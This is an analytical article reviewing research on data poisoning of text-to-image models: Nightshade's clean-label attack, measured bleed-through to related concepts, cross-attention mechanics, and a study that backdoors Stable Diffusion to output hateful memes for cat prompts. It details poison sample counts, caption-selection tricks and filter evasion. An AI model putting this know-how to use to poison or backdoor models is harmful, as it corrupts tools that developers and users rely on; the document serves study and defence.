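# How poisoning one concept in a text-to-image model damages other concepts

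## How an image generator learns words, and what it means to poison one

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, mostly scraped from the web and usually screened only by automatic filters. In data poisoning, someone posts images that teach a model a false association, a developer scrapes them, and the resulting model produces the wrong picture for some word.

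The most relevant experiments come from two University of Chicago papers. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported that about a hundred specially prepared images could make a model produce cats in response to prompts for dogs. The paper went online in 2023 and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The team also released the method as a program for artists who want to deter unlicensed scraping. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when an attacker poisons many words at once. Both papers use "concept" for a word or short phrase in a prompt, such as "dog", and *Nightshade* also applies it to styles such as "cubism". The targeted concept is the one the attacker aims to corrupt, and the destination concept is the one whose images appear instead.

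### One image and its caption

The Chicago experiments mostly used latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training. An image encoder first compresses each training image, such as a photograph captioned "a dog running in snow", into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, for instance, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. The part of the model between the encoder and decoder works only on latents, so an image that looks like a dog but has the latent of a cat affects training as a picture of a cat would.

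A separate text encoder converts the caption into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Rombach and colleagues trained this encoder jointly with the rest of the model. But in the Stable Diffusion models that the Chicago group poisoned, both encoders are already trained and stay frozen during further training, as Ding and colleagues point out. Poison samples can therefore change only what the model does with the vectors it receives, and cannot move "dog" nearer to "cat" in the text encoder's space.

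The part that changes is the denoiser. Training adds random noise to the latent, at a randomly chosen strength t, and the denoiser has to predict the noise from the noisy latent, the value of t and the caption's vectors. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, training minimises

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t the noisy latent, y the caption, τ the text encoder and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at a time under the guidance of the prompt, and decodes the result.

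The caption enters the denoiser through cross-attention. At every position in the image grid the model computes a query, Q = W_Q·φ(z_t), from φ(z_t), the denoiser's internal features at that point. Each token supplies a key, K = W_K·τ(y), and a value, V = W_V·τ(y). The match between query and key decides how much of each token's value flows into that part of the picture:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

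where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The three W matrices are learned, and much of the link between the word "dog" and the shape of a dog sits in them and in the layers around them. Researchers can plot the attention weights for a single token as a map over the generated image. Shan and colleagues did this for a Stable Diffusion 2 model in which they had poisoned "hat" and "handbag" with 200 samples. In the clean model the maps outlined a hat and a handbag; in the poisoned one they outlined a banana and a fork, the destination concepts.

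### Distance between words

Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which its developers trained on 400 million image-caption pairs so that an image and its true caption end up with similar vectors. In the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe, each vector has 512 entries. Words that people use in similar captions tend to land near each other, and the straight-line or L2 distance gives a number for how near:

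d(a, b) = √Σ(a_i − b_i)²

Shan and colleagues call two concepts semantically related when this distance is below 4.8, a value they chose by measuring distances between known synonyms. They used the cut-off to count the training data related to a concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million image-caption pairs, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049 per cent of captions, and "dragon" together with all its neighbours inside the cut-off accounts for 0.104 per cent. For "portrait", the shares are 0.17 and 3.28 per cent. Ding and colleagues later used the same cut-off to pick test words unrelated to any they had poisoned.

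The number 4.8 applies only to the encoder that produced it, since another encoder may place the same words closer together or farther apart. It measures the distance between synonyms, not how far poison spreads. Measuring that spread requires an experiment on a poisoned model.

There is still a reason to expect some connection. Suppose training on poison changes the key matrix W_K by an amount ΔW. The key for a word with vector a then shifts by ΔW·a, and the key for a word with vector b shifts by ΔW·b. These shifts differ by at most ‖ΔW‖·‖a − b‖, so words with nearly identical vectors have nearly identical shifts in their keys, and the same holds for their values. This explains why poisoning "dog" might also damage "puppy", but it is far from enough to predict the damage, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the difference, the denoiser has many non-linear layers after this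 step, and the denoiser receives one vector per token, whereas the distance compares one vector per concept.

### What a poison sample contains

A poison sample is an image-caption pair used to teach a model a false association. In dirty-label poison, the mismatch is easy to see, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. Shan and colleagues tried this version first, on 121 objects and styles. With 500 samples per concept, a model they trained from scratch produced the wrong image 77 per cent of the time according to an automatic classifier, and 82 per cent according to human judges. With 1,000 samples, the figures were 92 and 98 per cent.

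Dirty-label poison is also easy to remove. A developer can score how well each caption fits its image and discard the worst pairs. Such a filter caught 89 per cent of the dirty-label samples while discarding 10 per cent of the clean data. Clean-label poison is meant to get past this check. To a person, its image appears to match the caption, but small alterations make the image encoder represent it as the destination concept.

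Nightshade makes clean-label poison, in which each caption appears to match its image. The reasoning is that ordinary captions and photographs include much besides the concept itself and so pull a model in inconsistent directions, which means a small set of samples that all pull the same way can outweigh a much larger clean set. The captions therefore centre on the targeted concept. The images are real pictures of that concept, shifted in feature space towards typical pictures of the destination concept, with a limit on visible change. A person sees a dog and a caption about a dog, while the denoiser receives something close to the latent of a cat together with the vectors for "dog". In the Chicago tests, 50 such samples gave an attack success rate of 70 to 80 per cent and 200 gave more than 84 per cent. The caption-fit filter caught only 47 per cent of the poison samples. Those tests assumed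 that the attacker and the developer used the same image encoder. When the encoders differed, 200 samples still gave a success rate of at least 72 per cent.

The relevant comparison for these small numbers is the clean data for one concept, not the full training set of 600 million pairs. "Dog" accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the training data, and more than 92 per cent of the nouns in LAION-Aesthetic each appear in under 0.04 per cent of that dataset.

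### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate is the share of generated images that do not show the prompted concept. For each poisoned concept, Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images and used CLIP to assign each one the best-fitting label from a fixed list of 91 objects or 30 styles. Any label other than the prompted one counted as a success for the attacker. Clean models also fail this test in up to 8 per cent of images, so a single-digit rate does not indicate damage. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described the image, and counted the two lowest of five ratings as successes.

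Attack success rate records only whether each image shows the right concept. A dog with six legs, like one produced in the Nightshade tests, still counts as a dog. Raters judged 40 per cent of the "correct" images usable after 25 poison samples, and 20 per cent after 50. Images counted as "not a dog" also vary, from a crisp picture of a cat to a smear of colour. Attack success rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model that has swapped one concept for another from a model that no longer produces anything recognisable.

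The CLIP alignment score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and higher is better. It is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text. Hessel and colleagues saw values from roughly 0 to 0.4, and none were negative. In the Chicago group's figures, a clean Stable Diffusion XL scores 0.33 and random noise scores 0.20, so a drop of a few hundredths is large. The score also sometimes fails to detect a wrong object, which is the kind of error that poisoning a concept produces. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies that had one noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues treat any image above 0.236 as accurate, but they found images at 0.249 and 0.261 that were either wrong for the prompt or empty.

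FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. A separate network extracts features from every image, and the score is the distance between the two batches' feature statistics, so lower is better. Shan and colleagues computed it on 20,000 images generated from the captions in MSCOCO, a standard photograph collection. FID ignores which prompt produced which image, so a model that drew a cat for every dog prompt might score almost as well. Ding and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, call FID ineffective for judging how good images look and use an aesthetics score instead.

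Most of these numbers depend on CLIP. It supplies the distances between words, the classifier used to measure the attack success rate, and the alignment score, so a quirk in CLIP could distort all three. The human ratings are the best check on this, and for single-concept attacks they were generally higher than CLIP's figures.

### Training from scratch and continued training

Training from scratch starts with random weights in the denoiser. Shan and colleagues trained on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset, and each model took eight days on one high-end graphics processor. They followed the configuration of Rombach and colleagues exactly, so the text encoder may not have been frozen in this one model. Ding and colleagues used 150,000 pairs. Both groups used far fewer pairs than the hundreds of millions used to train a commercial product.

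Continued training starts from a finished model and updates it on new data. Developers do this routinely because starting over is expensive, and successive versions of Stable Diffusion were made this way. Ding and colleagues used 50,000 pairs for each update. The main text of the Nightshade paper gives 100,000 new pairs for each update, but its appendix gives 50,000, so every poison fraction for those runs is uncertain by a factor of two.

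The poison fraction is the number of poison samples divided by all samples in the training run under study, so it depends largely on the length of the run. A hundred poison samples make up 0.01 per cent of a from-scratch run on a million pairs, but 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of an update on 50,000 to 100,000 pairs. The fraction for an update excludes the roughly 600 million pairs the base model had already been trained on. Including them would lower it to about 0.00002 per cent.

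Clean samples from pretraining can reasonably be left out of the count because they survive only as weights, which new data can overwrite. The pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 clean samples related to each targeted concept, against 2,260 for the model trained from scratch. Yet 750 dirty-label samples were enough to corrupt a concept 85 per cent of the time in the pretrained models, not many more than the 500 that gave 77 per cent from scratch. If 0.1 per cent of captions mention a dog, an update on 100,000 random pairs contains only about a hundred clean dog captions, so a hundred poison samples would equal them in number. A result from continued training is therefore evidence about a short update in which the poison is concentrated, and does not show that the same fraction or number of poison samples would do equal harm in a full training run.

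### Two separate claims

Shan and colleagues reported both bleed-through and general collapse, and the two need different evidence. Bleed-through is damage to words related to the poisoned one. For example, an attacker poisons only "dog", but pictures for "puppy" or "husky" go wrong as well. If the damage spreads through closeness in the text encoder's space, the attack's success rate on other words should fall as their distance from the poisoned word grows.

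In general collapse, prompts of every kind supposedly stop producing usable images once an attacker has poisoned hundreds of concepts. Closeness to a single poisoned word cannot explain that. But with hundreds of targets scattered through the vocabulary, many untargeted words will be close to at least one of them, and extensive overlapping bleed-through could look like collapse. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that are far from every target and a measure that separates wrong images from unusable ones.

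## Poisoning one word: the Nightshade measurements by distance

If a poisoned model produces cats for "dog", a user could type "puppy" instead, unless the poison has also damaged "puppy". Shan and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion XL. They continued its training with 200 Nightshade samples aimed at "dog", then prompted it with related words they had not targeted. The pictures for those words were also wrong. To see how far the damage reached, the researchers sorted about 2,000 concepts by text-embedding distance from a targeted concept and measured the attack success rate at each distance.

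### Success rates at five distances

They ran the test with 100, 200 and 300 poison samples and used CLIP to judge the images. The attack success rates were:

| Distance from the targeted concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the targeted concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
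| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The attack's success rate falls with distance in every column, though the paper's caption for this table mistakenly says it rises. With 200 poison samples, the attack succeeds on the five closest words almost as often as on the targeted concept. Beyond a distance of 9, its success rate is no higher than the error rate of a clean model, which can reach 8 per cent.

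How far the damage spreads also depends on the number of poison samples. Between 100 and 300 samples, the targeted concept gains only 12 points, because it is already close to the maximum, while words at a distance of 6 to 9 gain 33.

The Chicago group's cut-off of 4.8 for related concepts falls inside the distance band from 3 to 6. With 200 poison samples, more than a third of the images fail even for words at distances between 6 and 9. Poisoning "dog" can therefore damage the images generated for words that the cut-off classes as unrelated. This affects how to interpret the later experiments on general collapse, which used the same cut-off.

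The bands differ greatly in size, so the success rates alone do not give the total damage. The following estimate is arithmetic on the published averages and does not appear in the paper. Suppose that 5 per cent of images would fail without any poison, which is the rate in the farthest band. With 200 samples, the extra failures in the other bands are then:

- Up to 3: 5 × (0.94 − 0.05) ≈ 4.5
- 3 to 6: 13 × (0.79 − 0.05) ≈ 9.6
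- 6 to 9: 52 × (0.36 − 0.05) ≈ 16.1

The sum is about 30, so poisoning one concept does as much damage as making 30 untargeted concepts fail every time, although the failures are spread unevenly over 70 of them. More than half of the total comes from words at distances between 6 and 9, where each word is damaged much less than "puppy" might be but there are many more words. The same calculation gives about 21 concepts for 100 samples and 41 for 300, with a background of 6 per cent in the last case.

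The weakest step in this estimate is the assumption that the 1,929 distant concepts suffer no damage. One percentage point in that band equals about 19 concepts, so rounding to whole percentages alone leaves an uncertainty of about 10 concepts in either direction. The average could also hide a few badly damaged concepts, because it would rise by only about one point if 20 distant concepts failed completely.

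An average of 5 per cent is weak evidence that every distant word is safe, because an average can hide severe damage to a few words. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) compared image generators before and after DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a handful of photographs. They used each model's pictures as the reference set in a recognition test, so a model that had lost the ability to draw a type of flower would score badly on that type. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, mean accuracy on 102 types of flower fell by only 2.9 points, but the standard deviation was 12.2 points, which Laria and colleagues interpret as severe damage to some classes and almost none to most. These models contained no poison, so the result does not show that Nightshade damages words this unevenly.

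### Why nearness should matter

Cross-attention may explain why the damage falls with distance, since changing its key or value matrix shifts similar vectors in similar ways.

Take the simplest change that training could make to such a matrix, a rank-one update. Let c be the vector for "dog" and u the change in output that the poison calls for:

ΔW = u·cᵀ / ‖c‖²

Applied to "dog", this gives ΔW·c = u, the full change. Applied to another vector b of the same length, it gives

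ΔW·b = u·cos θ

where θ is the angle between b and c. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the cosine between "dog" and "puppy" is 0.9 and the cosine between "dog" and "teapot" is 0.2. The update then shifts the output for "puppy" by 90 per cent of the intended amount and the output for "teapot" by 20 per cent. Only a vector at right angles to "dog" escapes completely. When all vectors have the same length r, the distance between two of them is r·√(2 − 2cos θ), or 0.45r for "puppy" and 1.26r for "teapot", so a smaller distance always means a larger share of the change.

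Gradient descent, which trains the denoiser, adds together many updates of this form, one for every token in every caption, with that token's vector in place of c. Captions about dogs therefore keep changing the matrices along directions that the vector for "puppy" largely shares.

Because the later layers are non-linear, a 20 per cent shift in a value does not make the image 20 per cent more like a cat. The model may draw an ordinary teapot until the shift is large enough to make it draw something else. That would fit the sharp fall in the success rate from 79 per cent to 36 and then to 5, but nobody has traced the effect through the layers of a poisoned model.

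Can a change to these matrices damage neighbouring words without help from the rest of the network? Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating this. They wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw, for example, a green dog whenever the prompt asked for a dog. Instead of training the model, they calculated new key and value matrices that would give "dog" the outputs it normally has in the phrase "a green dog". These matrices make up 2.2 per cent of the denoiser's parameters, and everything else stayed as it was. For a single token their formula reduces to

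ΔW = (v* − W·c)·cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

where v* is the desired output and λ is a penalty for departing from the old matrix. This is the rank-one update above, slightly weakened by λ.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits, each with five related prompts that should change ("a puppy", "a chihuahua") and five neighbouring prompts that should not ("a cat", "a wolf"). The share of images that CLIP classed as the new version rose from 10.5 to 88.1 per cent for the edited prompts and from 12 to 69 per cent for the related ones. For the neighbouring prompts, the share of images still showing the ordinary version fell from 90 to 68 per cent. Changing the matrices was therefore enough to spread an edit from "dog" to "puppy", and sometimes to "cat". A developer who watched only the scores for general quality would have missed the damage to neighbouring words, because those scores barely changed. FID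 went from 12.67 to 12.10 and the CLIP alignment score, on a scale of 100, from 31.24 to 30.88.

People who edit models treat this interference as a routine problem. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, warn that an edit which makes doctors female might do the same to teachers, so they add a term that keeps the outputs for a chosen list of other concepts close to their old values. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an editing method that uses the same linear maps and a similar term. Methods for erasing concepts also change these weights without any poison, and they too damage neighbouring concepts.

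Poisoning works through training, not a formula, so evidence from training is more relevant. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, trained Stable Diffusion on pictures of moongates, which are circular gates. When they allowed all the weights to change, the cross-attention layers changed most in proportion to their size, although they hold only 5 per cent of the parameters. *Textual Localization* (2024) measured training on six other concepts and found that the value matrices in those layers change more than the key or query matrices. When Kumari and colleagues trained only the key and value matrices, the model began to draw moongate-like pictures for "photo of a moon". The shared word "moon" makes bleed-through more likely in this case.

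Adding 200 real images with captions similar to the training caption largely prevented the problem. Clean pictures of moons could preserve the meaning of "moon" while the model learned "moongate". Clean images should also give some protection against poison, so a neighbouring concept with many of them in the training run should be damaged less than a rare one at the same distance. Text-embedding distance does not measure how many clean images a concept has.

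The Nightshade experiments provide evidence that clean data for one word also protects related words. Shan and colleagues ran their dirty-label attack on 15 objects that differed in how often they appear in the training data. Success depended strongly on how many captions contained the word or any concept within a distance of 4.8 from it, but only weakly on how many contained the word itself. In the model they trained from scratch, they also added clean data on concepts related to the target. The number of poison samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose in proportion to this related data, averaging 2 per cent of it. If clean pictures of puppies help to defend "dog", the model must have learned the two words partly together, and there is no obvious reason why poisoning one should not also damage the other.

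### Related words that lie far apart

Distance predicts the damage less well for words that are related but not near-synonyms. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples, Stable Diffusion XL also produced the wrong pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan" (Whelan is a well-known fantasy and science-fiction artist). The poisoning damaged images for "dragon" too, but unrelated prompts changed little. The researchers describe prompts like the Whelan and "dragon" ones as related to the targeted concept but far from it in the text encoder's space.

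The Nightshade paper gives no distance for either pair, but its training-data figures allow a partial check for "dragon". The word appears in 0.049 per cent of captions in LAION-Aesthetic, while "fantasy" and all concepts within 4.8 of it together account for only 0.047 per cent. A group that included "dragon" could not have a smaller share than "dragon" alone, so "dragon" must be more than 4.8 from "fantasy". The same may not be true of its distance from the phrase "fantasy art". "Dragon" could still lie between 6 and 9, where a third of images fail, so a few spoiled pictures of dragons are compatible with the success rates by distance.

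The test on artists' names is harder to reconcile with them. Shan and colleagues took 195 artists associated with 28 styles, poisoned each style, and asked for paintings by its artists without naming the style. With "cubism" poisoned, for example, they prompted the model for "a painting by Picasso". They ran the test on four models:

| Model | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
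| Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| DeepFloyd | 80% | 96% | 99% |

With 200 samples, the artists' names failed in 91 to 96 per cent of images, about as often as the styles themselves. In the distance table for Stable Diffusion XL, only words within 3 of the target fail that often. If "Picasso" is more than 6 from "cubism", the expected rate based on the table is 36 per cent or less, not 92. Either distance badly underestimates the damage to artists' names, or the names are closer to their styles than the description suggests. Publishing the 195 distances would show which explanation is correct.

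The artist results also lack a clean-model baseline. The error rate of under 8 per cent for clean models comes from prompts that name the object or style directly. A clean model might fail far more often when the prompt names only a painter, particularly one who is obscure or worked in several styles. Some of the 77 to 81 per cent at 100 samples could therefore be failures that a clean model would also produce.

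The problem is probably worst for the model trained from scratch. It was trained on Conceptual Captions, and the title of the paper that introduced this dataset describes the captions as "hypernymed", meaning that general terms replace specific ones. Such a model would have had little chance to learn what a Picasso looks like.

The increase from 100 to 300 samples is better evidence, because a constant weakness in the clean model could not cause it. The rate rose by 22 points in Stable Diffusion XL, by 19 in DeepFloyd and by 16 in the other two. So poisoning a style also damages the model's images for prompts that name its artists, though the published numbers do not show how much of the total failure the poison causes.

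### Shared training contexts as a rival explanation

"Puppy" can replace "dog" in most captions, whereas "Picasso" appears alongside "cubism" rather than replacing it. Words that people use together could share damage for reasons largely unrelated to the distance between their vectors.

The poison captions may have contained the artists' names. Nightshade takes its captions from real image-caption pairs. It keeps those that contain the targeted concept, ranks them by similarity to that concept and draws at random from the top 5,000. Real captions about cubism probably mention Picasso fairly often, and the procedure doesn't remove such names. Each time his name appeared in a poison caption, training would adjust the matrices along the vectors for "Picasso" as well as those for "cubism". That would poison "Picasso" directly, though unintentionally. The same might happen with "puppy" in captions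 about dogs, which would inflate the success rates at short distances.

Even if the poison captions don't contain the names, they can affect prompts that do, through the text encoder. The vector for each token also carries information from the other tokens in the prompt. *MACE* (2024) introduced a concept-erasure method partly to deal with this, since the vectors of the surrounding words can retain enough of a phrase to bring the unwanted concept back. In a caption about a cubist painting, the vector for "painting" therefore carries some information about "cubism", and a prompt for "a painting by Picasso" also uses the word "painting". The distance table reduces these effects to one number for each pair of concepts.

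Another possible explanation is the clean training that came before the poison. A model that has seen thousands of pictures labelled with both "cubism" and "Picasso" may use many of the same components to respond to either word. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) gives this some support by describing a way to find the particular cross-attention layers that control an attribute such as style. If a style and its artists depend on the same few layers, poison that alters those layers could harm both. But many unrelated styles may depend on them too, in which case shared layers alone would not explain why "fantasy art" poison had little effect on unrelated prompts.

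The linear-map explanation can also account for the artists if we stop using overall distance as the measure. How much an update affects a word depends on how far the word's vector points along the directions that training changed. Two vectors can share one such direction and still be far apart overall because they differ in many others. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to correct gender stereotypes. An edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female chief executives. The edit changed something that the two terms have in common, even though they aren't synonyms. Professions with the same stereotypical gender generally affected one another more strongly.

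These accounts are hard to separate fully, because CLIP learned its distances from captions and shared context is part of what makes two vectors close. A useful experiment would compare pairs of words at the same distance, including pairs that often appear together in captions and pairs that rarely do. It would also remove every untargeted test word from the poison captions. If "a painting by Picasso" still failed after that, direct exposure could not be the reason. Similarity between the pictures is another possible predictor, and research on hateful-meme poisoning has measured it.

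### Changing the captions while keeping the distance

Shan and colleagues tried one variation that bears on this question. In ordinary Nightshade, every poison caption contains the targeted word. In the broader version they searched all the captions in LAION-5B, a public collection of image-caption pairs, for those closest to the targeted concept, and kept the top 5,000 whether or not the word appeared in them. The resulting poison captions covered both the concept and its neighbours. The rest of the method stayed the same, and so did the model, Stable Diffusion XL. Each cell below gives the success rate for the ordinary captions and then for the broader ones:

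| Distance | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% → 84% | 96% → 94% | 97% → 96% |
| Up to 3 | 76% → 81% | 94% → 93% | 96% → 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% → 78% | 79% → 90% | 88% → 92% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% → 32% | 36% → 41% | 55% → 59% |
| Over 9 | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% | 6% → 6% |

The largest gain is 11 points, for words at distances between 3 and 6 with 200 samples. Shan and colleagues report a loss of under 1 per cent on the targeted concept, but the tables show a drop of two points with 200 samples. By the same arithmetic as before, the broader captions raise the total number of damaged concepts from about 30 to 34 with 200 samples, and from about 21 to 27 with 100. The difference is small with 300 samples because the closest words already fail almost every time.

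This improves the attack with little extra effort. It is more ambiguous as evidence about bleed-through, because a caption that mentions "puppy" poisons "puppy" directly, so some of the extra damage did not spread from another word. The comparison does show that distance cannot be the only factor. The distances between words and the number of samples were the same in both versions, yet the damage at a given distance changed with the wording of the captions. This favours an explanation in which the effect on a word depends on which words appear with it in the training data as well as on its position in the text encoder's space.

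The broader captions made no difference beyond a distance of 9. This supports the boundary, but only for the average word, and the captions were still close to the targeted concept.

### How reliable the numbers are

Shan and colleagues do not say how they used CLIP to score 2,000 different concepts. The classifier's list of 91 objects and 30 styles has no label for at least 1,879 of them, including "puppy". If they had used that list, every image of an unlisted concept would have counted as a success for the attacker, even a perfect picture of a puppy. The success rate in the farthest band would then have been close to 100 per cent, not 5, so they must have scored these images in some other way.

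How to read the table depends on which labels CLIP could choose from. If the researchers gave it all 2,000 concepts, CLIP might label a good picture of a puppy as a dog, and the table would count this as a successful attack. Such mistakes would be most common among close neighbours, so even a clean model would show some decline in "success" with distance. Subtracting the same 5 per cent from every band would then be too little, and the estimate of 30 damaged concepts would be too high. If CLIP could choose only between the prompted concept and the destination concept, the error for clean models could be low at every distance, but an image that showed neither would be hard to interpret.

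Either the clean model's success rate in each band or human ratings would resolve most of this. The paper provides human ratings for the targeted concepts but not for the tests by distance or on artists' names. Human ratings would be especially useful here because CLIP is most likely to confuse words that lie close together in its space.

At distances between 6 and 9, success rises from 22 per cent with 100 poison samples to 55 per cent with 300. Confusion between labels cannot explain this rise, because the words and presumably the scoring were the same in both cases. This is the strongest evidence in the table that the poison affects words outside the synonym cut-off.

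None of the tables has error bars, and the distance table doesn't include the number of targeted concepts behind each average. The paper's other results give a rough idea of the variation. For Stable Diffusion XL with 200 samples, success on the targeted concept is 96 per cent in the distance table but 91 per cent in two other tables. A five-point difference between two cells may therefore reflect only this variation, and that includes the increase from 36 to 41 per cent with broader captions. The fall from 79 to 36 per cent across a distance of 6 is far too large for such variation to explain.

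All the measurements by distance come from Stable Diffusion XL. The artist test shows that damage also reaches related words in three other models, including one trained from scratch, but it does not show how quickly the damage fades with distance. The boundaries at 3, 6 and 9, like the 4.8 cut-off, apply to only one text encoder.

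## Hateful-meme poisoning: predicting the spread from pictures

In October 2023, the month the Nightshade paper went online, a separate group described a similar spread of damage. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to produce a hateful meme whenever prompted with "a photo of a cat". Prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes then produced meme-like pictures too. The paper calls this bleed-through "side effects". Wu and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

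The attacker in this study trains a model for a client or shares one on a public site, and so controls the whole training set. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on every prompt except the chosen one. Bleed-through helps artists who use Nightshade, because it makes the poison harder to avoid, but it could expose this attack. Wu's group therefore looked for the cause of bleed-through and a way to limit it.

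### Twenty pictures with one caption

The group started from Stable Diffusion 2 and chose four memes that people use to demean particular groups, including an antisemitic caricature and a cartoon frog. For each meme, they took 50 close variants from a dataset of posts on the forum 4chan and gave every image the same caption, either "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". These mismatched pairs are dirty-label poison. They then trained the model further on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the pairs, for 40 passes over the set. With 20 pairs in the set and four used per weight update, this comes to about 200 updates.

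The training set for this basic attack consisted entirely of poison samples, whereas 200 poison samples make up 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the data in a Nightshade update.

Wu and colleagues measured success with BLIP, a network that, like CLIP, turns images and text into comparable vectors. They generated 100 images for a prompt and averaged the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the meme's. A score of 81 per cent therefore means an average cosine similarity of 0.81, not that 81 per cent of the images show the meme, so it can't be compared directly with the Chicago group's attack success rates. But it does provide a check that doesn't depend on CLIP.

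Five poison samples were enough for the antisemitic caricature, giving a score of 77.31 per cent for the cat prompt. Larger sets raised the score to as much as 81.34 per cent. The frog was harder to teach. Five samples gave 52.85 per cent, and the output mixed real cats with cartoon-style cats. With 50 samples, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. Twenty samples worked for all four memes, and most of the later tests use that number. The attack worked about equally well with other prompts containing the word "cat", such as "a picture of a cat".

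### Damage to ordinary captions

To see whether the model still worked on other prompts, Wu's group drew 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, generated one image for each, and computed FID against the real photographs. The clean model scored 40.4. The table gives the scores after poisoning "cat" with 20 samples, and after a repair that adds one clean picture of a dog to the training set.

| Meme | FID, poisoned | FID, with one clean dog picture |
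|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic caricature | 91.9 | 49.4 |
| Cartoon frog | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Third meme | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Fourth meme | 44.4 | 42.6 |

Only a small share of MSCOCO captions mention cats, so the rise from 40.4 to 91.9 is hard to explain unless pictures for many other captions changed too. Poisoning "dog" with the same caricature gave a similar score of 84.7.

The FID of 91.9 does not establish that poisoning a single target caused general collapse, because FID cannot distinguish unusable images from images that merely looked like the meme. The model also trained on only 20 near-identical pictures, and the moongate experiment of Kumari and colleagues suggests that such narrow training can damage a model even when the pictures are harmless. The table compares the poisoned model with the original model, so it cannot separate the effect of the false captions from the effect of the narrow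 training. A better baseline would be a model trained for 200 updates on 20 correctly captioned pictures of one cat. Every run poisoned only one concept, so the study is independent evidence of bleed-through from a single target but not evidence of what poisoning hundreds of targets would do.

For the other three memes, FID rose by only 4 to 6 points, even though dog prompts also produced pictures that resembled the memes. For this reason, *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), a study of attacks on text encoders, recommends testing many prompts close to the target instead of averaging over general captions.

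### Measuring similarity from pictures

Wu's group first suspected that "dog" was affected because cats and dogs are both animals. They then tried "airplane" and "truck" with the antisemitic caricature, and those prompts also produced unsafe images. They therefore asked how similar the concepts are within the model, rather than how similar they seem to people.

Their measure uses the clean model. It generates 100 images for each of two prompts, converts every image to a BLIP vector, and averages the cosine similarity over all 10,000 pairs:

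S(a, b) = (1/100²) · Σ_i Σ_j cos(x_i, y_j)

where x_i are the vectors of the images for prompt a and y_j those for prompt b. The group repeated this five times and averaged the results. Because the calculation needs no poisoned model, it can serve as a prediction made before the attack.

In slides for a talk about the paper, Wu and colleagues give these similarities to "cat":

| Concept | Similarity to "cat" |
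|---|---|
| Cat | 86.67% |
| Dog | 74.57% |
| Airplane | 66.72% |
| Truck | 62.23% |

Wu and colleagues report a similarity of 60.49 per cent for "truck". After poisoning, the less similar a concept was to the target, the less its pictures looked like the meme. They found this for both targets and all four memes. The pattern also held in a later test with "cartoon dog", "cartoon truck" and other cartoon subjects.

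The scale needs some care. Two different pictures of cats are not identical, which is why "cat" scores 86.67 against itself and not 100. If every vector has length 1, the double sum simplifies to

S(a, b) = x̄ · ȳ

where x̄ and ȳ are the average vectors for the two prompts. An average of very different vectors is short, so a concept with varied pictures gets a low score against everything, including its closest relatives. This matters little for cats and trucks but could matter a great deal for a style such as "fantasy art". Dividing S(a, b) by √(S(a, a)·S(b, b)) would remove the effect.

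It is also unclear what score unrelated concepts would get. Wu's group regard 60.49 per cent as fairly high and use it to explain why trucks were affected. But photographs have a lot in common whatever they show, and BLIP might give almost any two of them a cosine of about 0.6. If so, "truck" would be about as dissimilar from "cat" as a photographed object can be, and the score would not explain the damage. Scoring a few dozen random pairs of concepts would show whether this is the case.

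### How much the ranking proves

The evidence linking similarity to damage comes from only three untargeted concepts, the same three for every targeted meme. Three concepts can be ranked in six ways, so for any one meme, the similarity and damage rankings would match by chance one time in six. Because the concepts were reused, matches for other memes add less evidence than independent tests would.

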